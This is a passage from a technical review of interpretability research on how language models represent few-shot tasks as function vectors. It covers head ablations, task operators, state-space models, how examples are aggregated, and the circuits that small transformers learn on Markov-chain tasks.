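Insertion experiments show that later layers can use a vector, but the model may use other information when it processes an ordinary prompt. Hendel and colleagues partly addressed this problem by inserting a vector for one task into a prompt with examples of another. When the examples showed the next letter of the alphabet and the vector came from a capitalisation task, the model capitalised the letter in 77% of cases. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the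 model produced the "-ing" form in 95% of cases.

The later layers could have used the examples again but mostly did not, which suggests that the task representation is largely formed by that depth. However, the replacement also erased any information about the first task that the model had already computed at the last token. The test therefore doesn't show that an ordinary run depends on a query-independent vector.

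Ablation is a more direct test. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the heads that carry function vectors with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They scored every head for induction, using the test with a repeated random sequence, and for function vectors, using the average rise from the procedure of Todd and colleagues. They counted the top 2% of heads on each score as induction heads and function-vector heads, respectively.

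In seven of the models, no head was both an induction head and a function-vector head, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. The function-vector heads tended to lie slightly deeper in the network than the induction heads. The two scores were still correlated. A typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head had a higher function-vector score than the same share.

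Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads on 26 of the 37 tasks from the earlier work and tested them on the other 11 and 8 new tasks, to avoid choosing and judging heads on the same tasks. Each prompt had ten examples. They ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads, replacing each ablated head's output with its average over the task data.

Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. But removing induction heads also reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, and the effects of removing function-vector and induction heads converged as more heads were removed. The correlation between heads' function-vector and induction scores could explain this, because the two sets of removed heads increasingly overlapped. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment, removing induction heads but sparing the top 2% of function-vector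 heads, and vice versa.

With this control, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights had about the same effect as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy considerably. The difference grew with model size, and in the smallest model, removing either group had a similar effect. Earlier studies that found induction heads important for few-shot tasks had probably removed some induction heads that also carried function vectors.

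The results differed for Olsson and colleagues' measure, the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with at least 345 million weights, induction heads mattered more for this measure than function vector heads, although the difference shrank as the models grew. Below 160 million weights, neither group mattered much more than random heads. Induction heads can copy repeated names and phrases, which helps predict the later part of a long text, while few-shot tasks often require answers that the prompt does not contain. The two sets of results therefore mostly concern different abilities.

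Yin and Steinhardt's selection method favours function-vector heads. They chose these heads for their effect on few-shot tasks and then tested them on other few-shot tasks, whereas they chose induction heads using random tokens. This may exaggerate the difference between the two groups, but it does not explain why removing induction heads had no more effect than removing random heads.

Adding the function vector to prompts with shuffled labels restored most of the accuracy in most models, but not in Pythia 2.8B. Individual heads had low scores in Llama 2. Across models, head scores showed no clear trend with size, although the effect of ablation did. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that wider heads may carry stronger function vectors, because the two Pythia models with the highest scores have heads of 128 and 256 dimensions, while the heads in Pythia 2.8B have 80.

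### Heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the attention heads of the seven Pythia models across eight training checkpoints. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000 steps and strengthened gradually until training ended. Many of them had started as induction heads. Early in training, their induction scores were as high as those of heads that remained induction heads, but these scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

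Their preferred explanation is that heads learn induction first and then develop into function-vector heads. A head that already attends to the right place in the examples and copies from there may need only a limited change to pass on a more abstract description of the task. The timing fits, since few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared and continued to improve as function-vector heads developed. But some function-vector heads never had a high induction score, so a head can also develop this role without learning induction first.

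Alternatively, these heads might perform both functions throughout, and their induction scores might fall only because they acquire additional functions. If so, function-vector heads with low induction scores should matter less, but removing only those heads still reduced accuracy considerably. Neither observation shows that function-vector heads need induction heads in order to form. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to test this.

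### Heads that work against the correct answer

A group of heads can have a small total effect even if its members matter a great deal. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found this in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each prompt contained four examples, each of two numbers and a label, A or B. A hidden rule determined the label, such as A if the sum of the numbers was greater than 7. Wang selected heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended on the labels, a somewhat different criterion from Todd and colleagues'.

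Some of these heads supported the correct label and others suppressed it. In one setting, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-odds of the correct label by 0.25, and removing the suppressing heads raised them by 0.29. Removing both groups together changed almost nothing, so ablating all the heads at once would have made them seem irrelevant.

Setting the outputs of the suppressing heads to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family. The largest gain was from 54.6% to 61.4%, where guessing would give about 50%. The models were initially poor at these tasks, so it is unclear how much suppression occurs in tasks that a model does well. The heads' roles also depended on the task. For example, one group that suppressed correct answers under a number rule supported correct antonyms.

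### The same concept in another format

If a function vector represented the idea "give the opposite", it should not depend on the prompt's language or format. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They presented each of seven concepts, such as antonyms and cause and effect, as an open question in English, an open question in another language, and a multiple-choice question in English.

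Head-based function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors grouped by question type rather than by concept. This alone would be weak evidence that the vectors function differently, since very different vectors can have the same effect. *Steerable but Not Decodable* cites a study that found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all induced the same behaviour.

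A steering experiment by Opiełka and colleagues showed that an antonym vector's effect depends on the format of the questions it came from. They gave the model three antonym pairs, then two English words with their French translations, and then the query "salty". Without steering, the model favoured the French translation, and "sweet" had a probability of 2%. The antonym vector from open English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French questions instead raised the probability of the first syllables of French words for "sweet", and the vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of the opening bracket that begins answers in that format.

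These results are compatible with the antonym vector's success in ordinary sentences, because both the original prompts and the new texts in that experiment were open-ended and in English. The same heads also seem to be involved in all formats. When Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from open questions into multiple-choice prompts, they identified the same function-vector heads as before. The heads apparently write a different vector for each format, specifying both the relation and the form of the answer.

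These models also contain more abstract representations. Opiełka and colleagues compared the outputs of each head across 1,050 prompts and looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a concept, whatever the format. None of the five best heads by this measure was among the top five function-vector heads in any of the four models. The sum of their outputs, called a concept vector, raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points regardless of the prompt format it was extracted from. But concept vectors had almost no effect without examples, so they seem to strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests rather than start one. Patching also did not single out the heads that produce them. These heads might help the function-vector heads detect the task, or they might belong to a separate backup circuit.

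### Tasks for which one vector is not enough

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, offer a reason why a single vector should fail on certain tasks. They conjecture that an inserted vector acts like one additional example, whose input $x_v$ and output $y_v$ are weighted sums of the inputs and outputs in the original prompt. A layer of linear attention that sees only this example takes one gradient step on it and predicts

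$$\hat y=W x_q,\qquad W\propto y_v x_v^{\top}.$$

The matrix $W$ has rank one, so all its outputs are multiples of a single vector, here $y_v$. Such a matrix cannot swap two arbitrary vectors. If $Wa=b$ and $Wb=a$, then $a$ and $b$ are both multiples of $y_v$, so $b=ca$ for some number $c$. This gives $a=Wb=cWa=cb=c^2a$, so $c$ is either 1 or −1, and $W$ can only swap a vector with itself or with its negative.

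Dong and colleagues tested this prediction in Llama 7B with tasks that run in both directions, such as switching the case of every letter. Whole-state vectors were 91% accurate at changing lowercase letters to uppercase and 99% accurate at the reverse, but 55% accurate on the mixed task, where ten examples in the prompt gave 100%. On switching verbs between the present tense and the "-ing" form, the vectors reached 41% and examples in the prompt reached 80%. The two exceptions were copying (98%) and antonyms (73%, compared with 83% for examples in the prompt). Dong and colleagues relate the success on antonyms to the case $b=-a$, in which the two words have opposite representations.

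The theory predicts which tasks fail, but it cannot describe the whole computation in Llama. A rank-one matrix maps every query to the same direction or its opposite, so it could not produce 26 different capital letters, yet the vector did so almost without error. On the mixed task, the model could still find the right letter but not the right case. Perhaps the later layers can change a letter's case and the vector only has to indicate whether to use upper or lower case. That signal would become ambiguous when the vector averages over examples of both kinds.

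Inserting several vectors improved accuracy slightly more than inserting one. Dong and colleagues took prompts with four examples and replaced the hidden state at each arrow with a separate vector. In Llama 13B, accuracy on two-way tasks was 67.2% with the examples alone, 70.4% with one inserted vector, and 72.5% with a vector at every arrow.

Later models have similar problems with other tasks. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, compared the methods in four models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. The results for Qwen3 with 8 billion weights were:

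| Task | No examples | Head-based vector | Whole-state vector | Task operator | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0% | 37% | 49% | 67% | 69% |
| Capital letters | 0% | 98% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing a sequence | 0% | 21% | 9% | 60% | 67% |
| Removing duplicates | 0% | 57% | 9% | 66% | 77% |
| Maths word problems | 59% | 64% | 74% | 79% | 91% |

In the other three models, the head-based vectors did worse at reversing (0–6%) and at removing duplicates (2–16%).

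The task operator, Xiong and colleagues' own method, follows from an exact identity. When the prompt contains examples, each head divides its attention between them and the remaining tokens. If $w$ is the share that goes to the remaining tokens, the output of the head is

$$u=w\,u'+b .$$

Here $u'$ is what the head would output if it attended only to the remaining tokens, and $b$ is the contribution of the examples. The examples therefore add $b$ to the output and also weaken what the head takes from the query. A task operator stores the averages of $w$ and $b$ for every head and applies them in a prompt without examples. Because $w$ multiplies the current $u'$, the operator's effect depends on the query, whereas a function vector adds the same vector every time.

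The effect of an intervention also depends on its position. In Qwen3-4B, the full operator reversed sequences with 39% accuracy. When Xiong and colleagues applied it only at the fixed tokens of the prompt format, accuracy on reversal fell to 8%, while accuracy on changing text to capital letters stayed at 100%. For reversal, the examples evidently act partly at the query and answer tokens, where a vector at the end of the prompt has no influence.

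Function vectors also work better for one negation task than for another. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) used sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". The first task was to find the negating word ("not"), and the second was to find its scope, the words it negates ("call customer service often"). They tested only sentences the model had handled correctly when given ten examples. Inserting the vectors gave accuracies of about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 for the negating word, but between 0% and 50% for the scope, depending on the model and the form of the answer.

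The vectors may have failed partly because a scope is usually several words long, but they also did poorly when the model had to name only the scope's last word. Whole-state vectors did better than head-based ones on the scope tasks, especially in later layers. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that replacing the state can overwrite the results of earlier layers, while adding a vector cannot.

### State-space and hybrid models

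Function vectors are not specific to transformers. A state-space model such as Mamba keeps a fixed-size summary of the text, which it updates at every token, instead of attending to all earlier tokens. Hybrid models combine state-space layers with attention. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) applied the method of Todd and colleagues to six models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights: two transformers, two hybrids, Mamba and its successor Mamba2. They treated the heads of the state-space layers like attention heads.

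Adding function vectors to prompts without examples improved accuracy on tasks such as naming capital cities in the transformers, the hybrids and Mamba. In the hybrids, the improvement came mainly from the attention heads. Mamba2's accuracy hardly improved, although removing its top-scoring heads reduced accuracy about as much as in the other models. Mamba2 therefore needed these heads for the tasks, even though adding their average outputs did not induce the task.

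Wang and colleagues speculate that Mamba2 uses a different mechanism. They also point out that its heads are small, so each may hold too little information about the task. Head size also makes the comparison with Mamba uneven, because Mamba's layers are not divided into heads. The researchers treated each Mamba layer as a single head, so they inserted much more at once than in Mamba2.

The effect of function vectors also depended on the type of task. They helped less, and less reliably, with classifying text by sentiment or detecting hate speech than with recalling facts, and in Qwen 2.5 they reduced classification accuracy. In most of the models, the highest-scoring heads were also largely different for the two types of task. To recall a country's capital, the model only has to determine which fact to retrieve, because the fact is already stored in its weights. To classify a paragraph, it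 also has to combine information from many words of the query, and a fixed vector at the last token can't supply that information.

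## How the examples are combined into a function vector

A function vector appears at the last token of a prompt, but its task information comes from the word pairs earlier in the prompt. Experiments on Gemma-2, a family of open language models from Google, show that these pairs influence one another before contributing to the vector, although a weighted sum still describes the vector well.

### Which links the model needs

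Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced how information flows through the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model on five tasks: copying a word, capitalising it, giving the past tense of a verb, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. They treated each input, output and separator in the prompt as one position and looked for the links between positions that the model needs. To cut the link from position A to position B, they replaced the keys and values that B reads from A with those from a prompt of random words in the same format. They did this in all heads and layers at once, while other positions still received the original information from A.

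They began with a circuit that processes every example in isolation. Each input informs its own output, and the last token reads from these outputs and from the query. Where this was not enough, they added links between examples. The table shows the accuracy with ten examples in the prompt:

| Task | Full model | Isolated examples | Selected circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 96% | 96% |
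| Past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Athlete's sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Country's capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Capitalising | 99% | 55% | 97% |

The selected circuits keep at least 90% of the full model's accuracy. For copying, the circuit with isolated examples is enough, while the capitals and capitalising tasks depend heavily on links between examples. The same circuits kept at least 90% in the versions with 9 and 27 billion weights, where isolated examples reached only 16% and 34% on capitalising. Each figure comes from 100 test prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

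The links between examples are mostly in the lower half of the layers, and the links to the last token are mostly in the middle and upper layers. Most of the heads that write the function vector belong to this later stage. The model therefore first contextualises the examples, adding information from earlier examples to the representations of later ones, and then aggregates the results at the last token.

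To find out what information a link carries, Bakalova and colleagues replaced its keys and values with those from altered prompts. When the last token read from other countries with their correct capitals, accuracy stayed the same, so these links carry the task rather than the particular words. With mismatched pairs such as "France: London", the model failed on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, which pairs athletes with sports, it kept more than 90% of its accuracy, so it apparently infers this task from the kinds of words alone.

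The links between examples often carry only this cruder information. In the capitals task, replacing earlier countries with other countries did no harm, but replacing them with random words often made the model copy a word instead of naming a city.

In a further test, the researchers took only the keys, or only the queries, on the links to the last token and replaced them with those from other prompts for the same task. Accuracy changed by at most four points, so an example's contribution hardly depends on its similarity to the query word. This differs from an induction head and from the regression constructions, where the product $x_i\cdot x_q$ sets the weight of each example.

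### A pair that fits two rules

Contextualisation matters most when some examples are ambiguous, as in this prompt:

> let: let, make: made, swim:

In the prompt "let: let, make: made, swim:", the first pair fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word". The second fits only the past tense, so the answer should be "swam". An ideal Bayesian predictor would not change its odds between the two rules after "let: let", and would rule out copying after "make: made". A circuit that processes each example separately and then averages the results cannot ignore the first pair so easily. If "let: let" is represented as an example of copying, it shifts the average towards copying, even though it is not evidence for copying over the past tense.

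Bakalova and colleagues tested this with ten verb pairs, seven of them ambiguous. The full model was still 95% accurate, but the accuracy of the circuit with isolated examples fell to 56%, and most of its errors were copies of the query. Adding links between neighbouring inputs and between neighbouring outputs raised accuracy to 68%. A larger set of links, many of them through the separators, raised it to 90%.

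These links could help in two ways. The ambiguous pairs could take in the rule from the clear ones, so that "let: let" comes to represent the past tense. Or the clear pairs could change in response to the ambiguous ones, so that they outweigh them. The researchers tested both ideas by replacing the keys and values that the last token reads from one group of pairs:

| Pairs with replaced keys and values | Taken from prompts with only ambiguous pairs | Taken from prompts with only clear pairs |
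|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous pairs | 90% | 94% |
| Clear pairs | 2% | 46% |

Without replacement, accuracy was 90%. The ambiguous pairs therefore don't need information about the clear ones. But the clear pairs lose much of their effect if they come from a prompt without ambiguous pairs, even though they still show the right rule. This supports the second explanation.

In the short prompt above, the model can adjust how it processes "make: made" based on "let: let" because "make: made" comes later. The model reads from left to right, so if the order were reversed, any such adjustment would have to happen at the last token.

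### A weighted sum of single-example vectors

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examines the aggregation step in six Gemma-2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 27 billion weights. It covers five ordinary tasks and five with ambiguous examples, and extracts a function vector from each individual prompt instead of averaging over many prompts. To isolate the contribution of example $i$, the researchers blocked the last token's attention to all other examples. This gave a single-example vector $v_i$. They then fitted the full vector as

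$$v\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,v_i ,$$

with the same weights $w_i$ for a whole batch of prompts.

In Gemma-2 2B, the average cosine similarity between the fitted and actual vectors was at least 0.925, and the fit explained at least 87.5% of the variance. The fitted vectors also worked when inserted into prompts without examples. Their accuracy was at least 97% of that of the full vectors, according to the conference slides for *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*.

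Some additivity is inevitable because an attention head outputs a weighted sum. If we ignore attention to the query, the formula holds exactly for a single head in a single prompt, with the head's attention shares as the weights $w_i$. But a function vector adds up the outputs of 20 to 70 heads in these models, and each head can distribute its attention differently in each prompt, so we need evidence that one set of weights works for all of them.

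In control experiments, the researchers combined single-example vectors from the wrong prompts, and the cosine similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85. When they randomly scrambled the directions, it fell almost to zero. Much of the good fit therefore comes from a direction that the prompts share, and only the remaining improvement depends on the particular examples.

Dong and colleagues had derived a similar sum for linear attention, where the first layer writes weighted sums of the examples at the arrows between inputs and outputs. These sums improved the model's predictions only when training randomly dropped tokens, because they then served as backup copies of the examples. When the researchers altered one example at a time in a language model, later examples changed the vector more than earlier ones, as the theory predicts for models that read from left to right.

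Averaging over more examples should also make the vector more reliable. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) reports that with more examples, vectors for the same task vary less and vectors for different tasks move further apart.

### Routing and content

Contextualisation can improve the vector through routing (queries and keys), by changing which examples the last token attends to, or through content (values), by changing what it receives from them. With invented numbers, the prompt "let: let, make: made, swim:" shows the difference. Let a score of −1 stand for copying and +1 for the past tense. In isolation, "let: let" has a score of −0.5 and "make: made" a score of 1. The table gives the score of their weighted sum:

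| Weights of the two pairs | "let: let" stays at −0.5 | "let: let" moves to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Better routing alone raises the score from 0.25 to 0.70, and better content alone raises it to 0.50. Later layers then have to apply the resulting vector to "swim".

In real models, links between examples considerably change how the function-vector heads distribute their attention. One test gave Gemma-2 2B past-tense prompts with ten pairs, of which the third, sixth and ninth were clear and the rest ambiguous. The three clear pairs received 32% of the heads' attention without the links and 61% with them. The third pair alone rose from 9% to 27%, while each ambiguous pair ended up with 4–6%. On ordinary prompts, the links instead spread attention more evenly, which reduced a preference for the most recent examples.

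A weaker preference for clear pairs remains without contextualisation. This weaker preference disappeared when the researchers gave ambiguous pairs the keys of clear ones. This also explains why swapping keys had no effect on Bakalova and colleagues' ordinary prompts, where all the examples were about equally clear.

To separate routing from content, *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* combines queries and keys from a run with or without links between examples with values from either run. Let $F(r,c)$ be the accuracy of the resulting function vector, where $r$ and $c$ are 1 if routing and content, respectively, come from the run with links, and 0 otherwise. The contribution of routing is its average effect under both kinds of content:

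$$\phi_{\text{routing}}=\tfrac12\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big].$$

The contribution of content is calculated the same way, and the two contributions add up to the total gain. For the invented scores above, routing contributes 0.375 and content 0.175.

The study applied this to 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, prompt length and arrangement of the examples. Routing contributed at least five percentage points of accuracy in 146 of them, and content did so in 56. Content reached this threshold without routing in only three combinations, and it sometimes reduced accuracy. The clear pairs thus seem to outweigh the ambiguous ones mainly because they receive more attention. The earlier patching experiment could not show this because it replaced keys and values together. On ordinary tasks, neither routing nor content reached the threshold in 48 of 90 combinations.

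The last token's query vector also contributes to the routing, and in most ambiguous tasks it depends mainly on the examples. In one such task, the function vector's accuracy fell from 52% to 19% when the query vector came from a prompt with unrelated examples, but only to 39% when just the query word was different. The exception was capitalising, where the query word mattered more.

### How far additivity can hold

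The sum describes the last step, after the examples have already influenced one another. In an intact model, $v_i$ is the contribution of example $i$ in the presence of the earlier examples, and removing an earlier example could change both $v_i$ and its weight. Adding up vectors from separate one-example prompts might therefore give a different result.

Additivity probably survives because contextualisation changes the content only moderately. With the routing held fixed, average function vectors with and without contextualised values had cosine similarities between about 0.75 and 0.98. The weights changed much more. For past-tense prompts with five pairs, of which the second and fourth were clear, the fitted weights were:

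| Pair | 1 | 2 (clear) | 3 | 4 (clear) | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without links between examples | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| With links | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

One set of weights can describe this shift because the clear pairs were always in the same positions. If they moved from prompt to prompt, the weights would have to depend on the content of the examples, and fixed weights would fit less well. The fit was also worse in a preliminary test with 20 examples. In two intact Gemma models, the cosine similarity was 0.85–0.92, and the fitted vectors had 82–112% of the full vectors' accuracy.

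Exact additivity is possible in a simple theoretical case. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* analyses a one-layer softmax model that must distinguish two rules, with a training loss that penalises long example vectors and abrupt changes in the output. In the best solution, every clear example of the first rule has the same vector $u$, and every clear example of the second has $-u$. An ambiguous example on its own must lead to a prediction halfway between the rules, so its vector cannot be $u$. But adding it to clear examples of the first rule must leave the average at $u$, which is possible only if it receives no attention. In this solution, the examples don't influence one another's vectors, only the routing of attention among them. In Gemma, each ambiguous pair still received a small share of the attention, 4–6%.

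The dependence between examples is stronger in arithmetic tasks. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied prompts in which the rule is to add a fixed number between 1 and 30. It found that three of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3 with 8 billion weights carried most of the information about this number. Replacing the outputs of these heads with their averages over all the rules reduced accuracy from 87% to 43%.

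Hu and colleagues also found that when the signal from one example contained an error, the signals from later examples often shifted in the opposite direction. Suppose the rule is to add 5, but the first example signals 7. An independent second example would signal 5, and the average would be 6. A second example that corrects the error would signal 3, which brings the average to 5. Both cases add two contributions, but the 3 depends on the first example's error and is not a separate estimate of the rule.

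## Recognising a known task or computing from the examples

A function vector for opposites might retrieve a rule that the model stored during training, or encode one inferred from the prompt. Brown and colleagues left this question open for GPT-3. Gibson and colleagues could answer it for a two-layer transformer trained on their Markov chain task because they had chosen the $K$ training chains. The network recognises which stored transition table applies when $K$ is small, and estimates the transition probabilities from the sequence when $K$ is large. The two strategies use different circuits, and the circuit that recognises stored tables builds a function vector.

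### Four strategies

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) introduced this setting in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. They found that a weighted mixture of four strategies reproduced the predictions of such networks almost exactly. Each strategy either memorises or generalises, and uses the frequencies of either single states or pairs of neighbouring states.

A generalising strategy uses only the sequence. It predicts the next state from how often each state has appeared or, like an induction head, from which states have followed the current one.

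A memorising strategy also has the transition tables $T_1,\dots,T_K$ of all the training chains. It averages these tables, weighting each by the posterior probability of its chain:

$$\hat P(b\mid a)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,T_k(b\mid a),\qquad w_k\propto\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_k(s_i)\quad\text{or}\quad w_k\propto p_k(s_1)\prod_{i=2}^{n}T_k(s_i\mid s_{i-1}).$$

Here $a$ is the current state, $b$ is a possible next state, and $p_k(s)$ is the long-run frequency of state $s$ in chain $k$. The first formula for $w_k$ is for identifying the chain from single states, and the second is for identifying it from pairs. Both give Bayesian predictions under a prior that allows only the $K$ training chains, while the generalising strategies use a prior over all possible chains.

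Suppose the training set consists of the two chains described earlier, which both spend five sixths of their time in state A but move from B to A with probabilities of 50% and 83%, respectively. The first chain now produces the sequence AAAAAABBBAAAAAAAB. The strategies give these probabilities for A as the next state:

| Strategy | After these 17 states | After a very long sequence |
|---|---|---|
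| Generalising from single states | 74% | 83% |
| Generalising from pairs | 40% | 50% |
| Memorising, with single states | 67% | 67% |
| Memorising, with pairs | 56% | 50% |

The right answer is 50%. Single states cannot distinguish these two chains, so memorising with single states can do no better than the average of 50% and 83%. Memorising with pairs comes closest after 17 states because it only has to choose between two tables, whereas generalising from pairs relies on three observed transitions out of B. In the actual task, with 128 chains, memorising with pairs comes close to its best loss after about 100 states, while generalising from pairs needs about 10,000 states to reach a similar loss. On a new chain, however, the memorising strategies fail because none of the stored tables is correct.

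### Four phases

Gibson and colleagues trained networks on 8 to 1,024 chains for up to a million steps and compared their predictions with those of the four ideal strategies. At almost every combination of training time and $K$, the network's predictions were close to those of one strategy. The researchers call each region where the network is close to a particular strategy a phase.

All the networks first generalised from single states. Those trained on fewer than about 94 chains then began to memorise, first with single states and gradually with pairs. With more chains, the networks switched abruptly to generalising from pairs when an induction head formed. For a range of $K$ above this threshold, the network later switched from generalising to memorising with pairs, so its error on new chains rose again while its training loss kept falling. Park and colleagues had seen this transient generalisation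 in a network trained on 128 chains, whose error on new chains dropped after about 600 steps and then increased.

The attention patterns changed along with the predictions. The first attention layer averaged over the whole sequence in both single-state phases and attended to the previous state in both pair phases. In the pair phases, the second attention layer concentrated on matches with the current state when the network generalised, and spread its weight over the whole sequence when the network memorised.

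### The task recognition head

Gibson and colleagues call the circuit that memorises with pairs a task recognition head. It works in four steps:

1. The first attention layer copies the previous state into each position.
2. The first feedforward block turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i)$.
3. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence, which gives the function vector $\varphi_n$.
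4. The second feedforward block combines $\varphi_n$ with the current state and outputs the probabilities of the next state.

As formulas, with $\psi$ for the last step,

$$\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad \hat P_n=\psi(s_n,\varphi_n).$$

The function vector is a pooled statistic. Unlike the output of an induction head, it hardly depends on the current state. That state affects the prediction only in the last step.

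The encoding $\lambda$ must be nonlinear, because otherwise the averaging destroys the information about pairs. A linear encoding has the form $\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i)=f(s_{i-1})+g(s_i)$, and its average is the average of $f$ plus the average of $g$. Each of these depends only on how often the single states occur. Compare the repeating sequences AABBAABB… and ABABABAB…, in which A and B are equally frequent. Any linear encoding gives both the same average in the long run. A single unit of a feedforward block can tell them apart by computing

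$$\max(0,\;[s_{i-1}=A]+[s_i=A]-1),$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 for the pair AA and 0 for every other pair, so its average is 1/4 in the first sequence and 0 in the second. Attention cannot do this alone, since with fixed weights it only adds up linear functions of its inputs.

The circuit that memorises with single states is simpler. The first attention layer averages the states themselves, and the two feedforward blocks turn this average and the current state into a prediction. This strategy uses only single-state frequencies, so the states need no nonlinear encoding before the averaging.

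### Evidence for the function vector

Gibson and colleagues found the circuit by ablating the connections between blocks one at a time. In a network trained on 32 chains, a small set of connections retained much of the performance. With 64 and 128 chains, the corresponding small circuits did poorly, and adding single connections improved them only slightly. The four steps therefore simplify how these networks work, since their blocks also interact in other ways.

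Patching gave clearer results, including for the larger numbers of chains. The researchers ran the network on a sequence from chain B, saved the output of the second attention layer, and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from chain A. The network then predicted what chain B would do next from the current state of the A sequence. The last feedforward block therefore takes the identity of the chain from the function vector and the current state from elsewhere. Patching the averaged states had a similar effect in networks that memorised with single states.

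During training, the function vector's estimated information about the chain also rose towards $\log_2K$ bits, the amount needed to identify one of $K$ equally likely chains (5 bits for 32 chains). The estimate treats the vectors from each chain as normally distributed.

A vector that identifies the chain could contain either the probability of each training chain or the pair frequencies from which these probabilities follow. The researchers trained linear decoders to extract the chain's identity or the transition frequencies from the vector. Because each kind of information reveals something about the other, they also constructed two sets of reference vectors for comparison, one optimised for identity and one for frequencies. The decoders recovered frequencies less accurately from the network's own vectors than from the reference vectors optimised for identity. They recovered identity more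 accurately from the network's vectors than from the reference vectors optimised for frequencies, as long as $K$ was not too large for the size of the vector. This suggests that the vector encodes the posterior over the training chains rather than the raw statistics.

### A race between two circuits

The threshold near 94 chains is sharp. Of 64 networks trained with $K=94$ and different random seeds, some formed an induction head early, while others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race between the induction circuit and the circuit that memorises with single states. In a simplified description, the network mixes the predictions of the two circuits,

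$$\hat P=g\,\hat P_{\text{ind}}+(1-g)\,\hat P_{\text{mem}},$$

and training adjusts both the weight $g$ and the circuits. The weight shifts towards whichever circuit currently gives the correct state the higher probability. It also multiplies the gradients that improve the circuits. If the memorising circuit has 90% of the weight, the gradient for the induction circuit carries a factor of only 0.1. An early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would eventually have predicted better. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, but the time an induction head needs to form hardly depends on $K$, so the induction circuit wins once $K$ is large enough.

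Two interventions support this account. In the first, the researchers reduced the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state by a factor of ten, without changing the forward pass, and trained for longer to compensate. This slowed learning of the induction circuit but not memorisation with single states, and the threshold roughly doubled. In the second, they gave the last feedforward block a learned vector for the true chain, and the threshold rose about tenfold. The second intervention speeds up memorising but also spares the network from having to identify the chain, so the first is the cleaner test.

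*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studied a task that a network can solve either from the context or from its weights, and concluded that the strategies help each other as well as compete. This help may explain why in-context learning appears even when another strategy eventually dominates. The circuits of Gibson and colleagues are compatible with this, since the induction circuit and the task recognition head both begin by copying the previous state.

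### The limit of memorisation

Above the first threshold, the network generalises for a while before it starts to memorise with pairs. The wait grows with the number of chains, approximately as

$$\Delta\tau\propto(K_2-K)^{-2},\qquad K_2\approx7{,}000 .$$

By this formula, the wait is four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000. The wait becomes infinite at $K_2$, so the network should generalise permanently above this second threshold.

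Nobody has observed the second threshold directly, because the training loss keeps falling slowly and a network might still memorise later. Gibson and colleagues therefore made a second estimate from the share of chains that a network memorises. They counted a chain as memorised if the network did better on it than the ideal strategy of generalising from pairs. Networks trained on more than about 256 chains memorised only some of them, and the share fell roughly in a straight line that would reach zero near 5,000 chains. The two estimates agree fairly well, but both are extrapolations.

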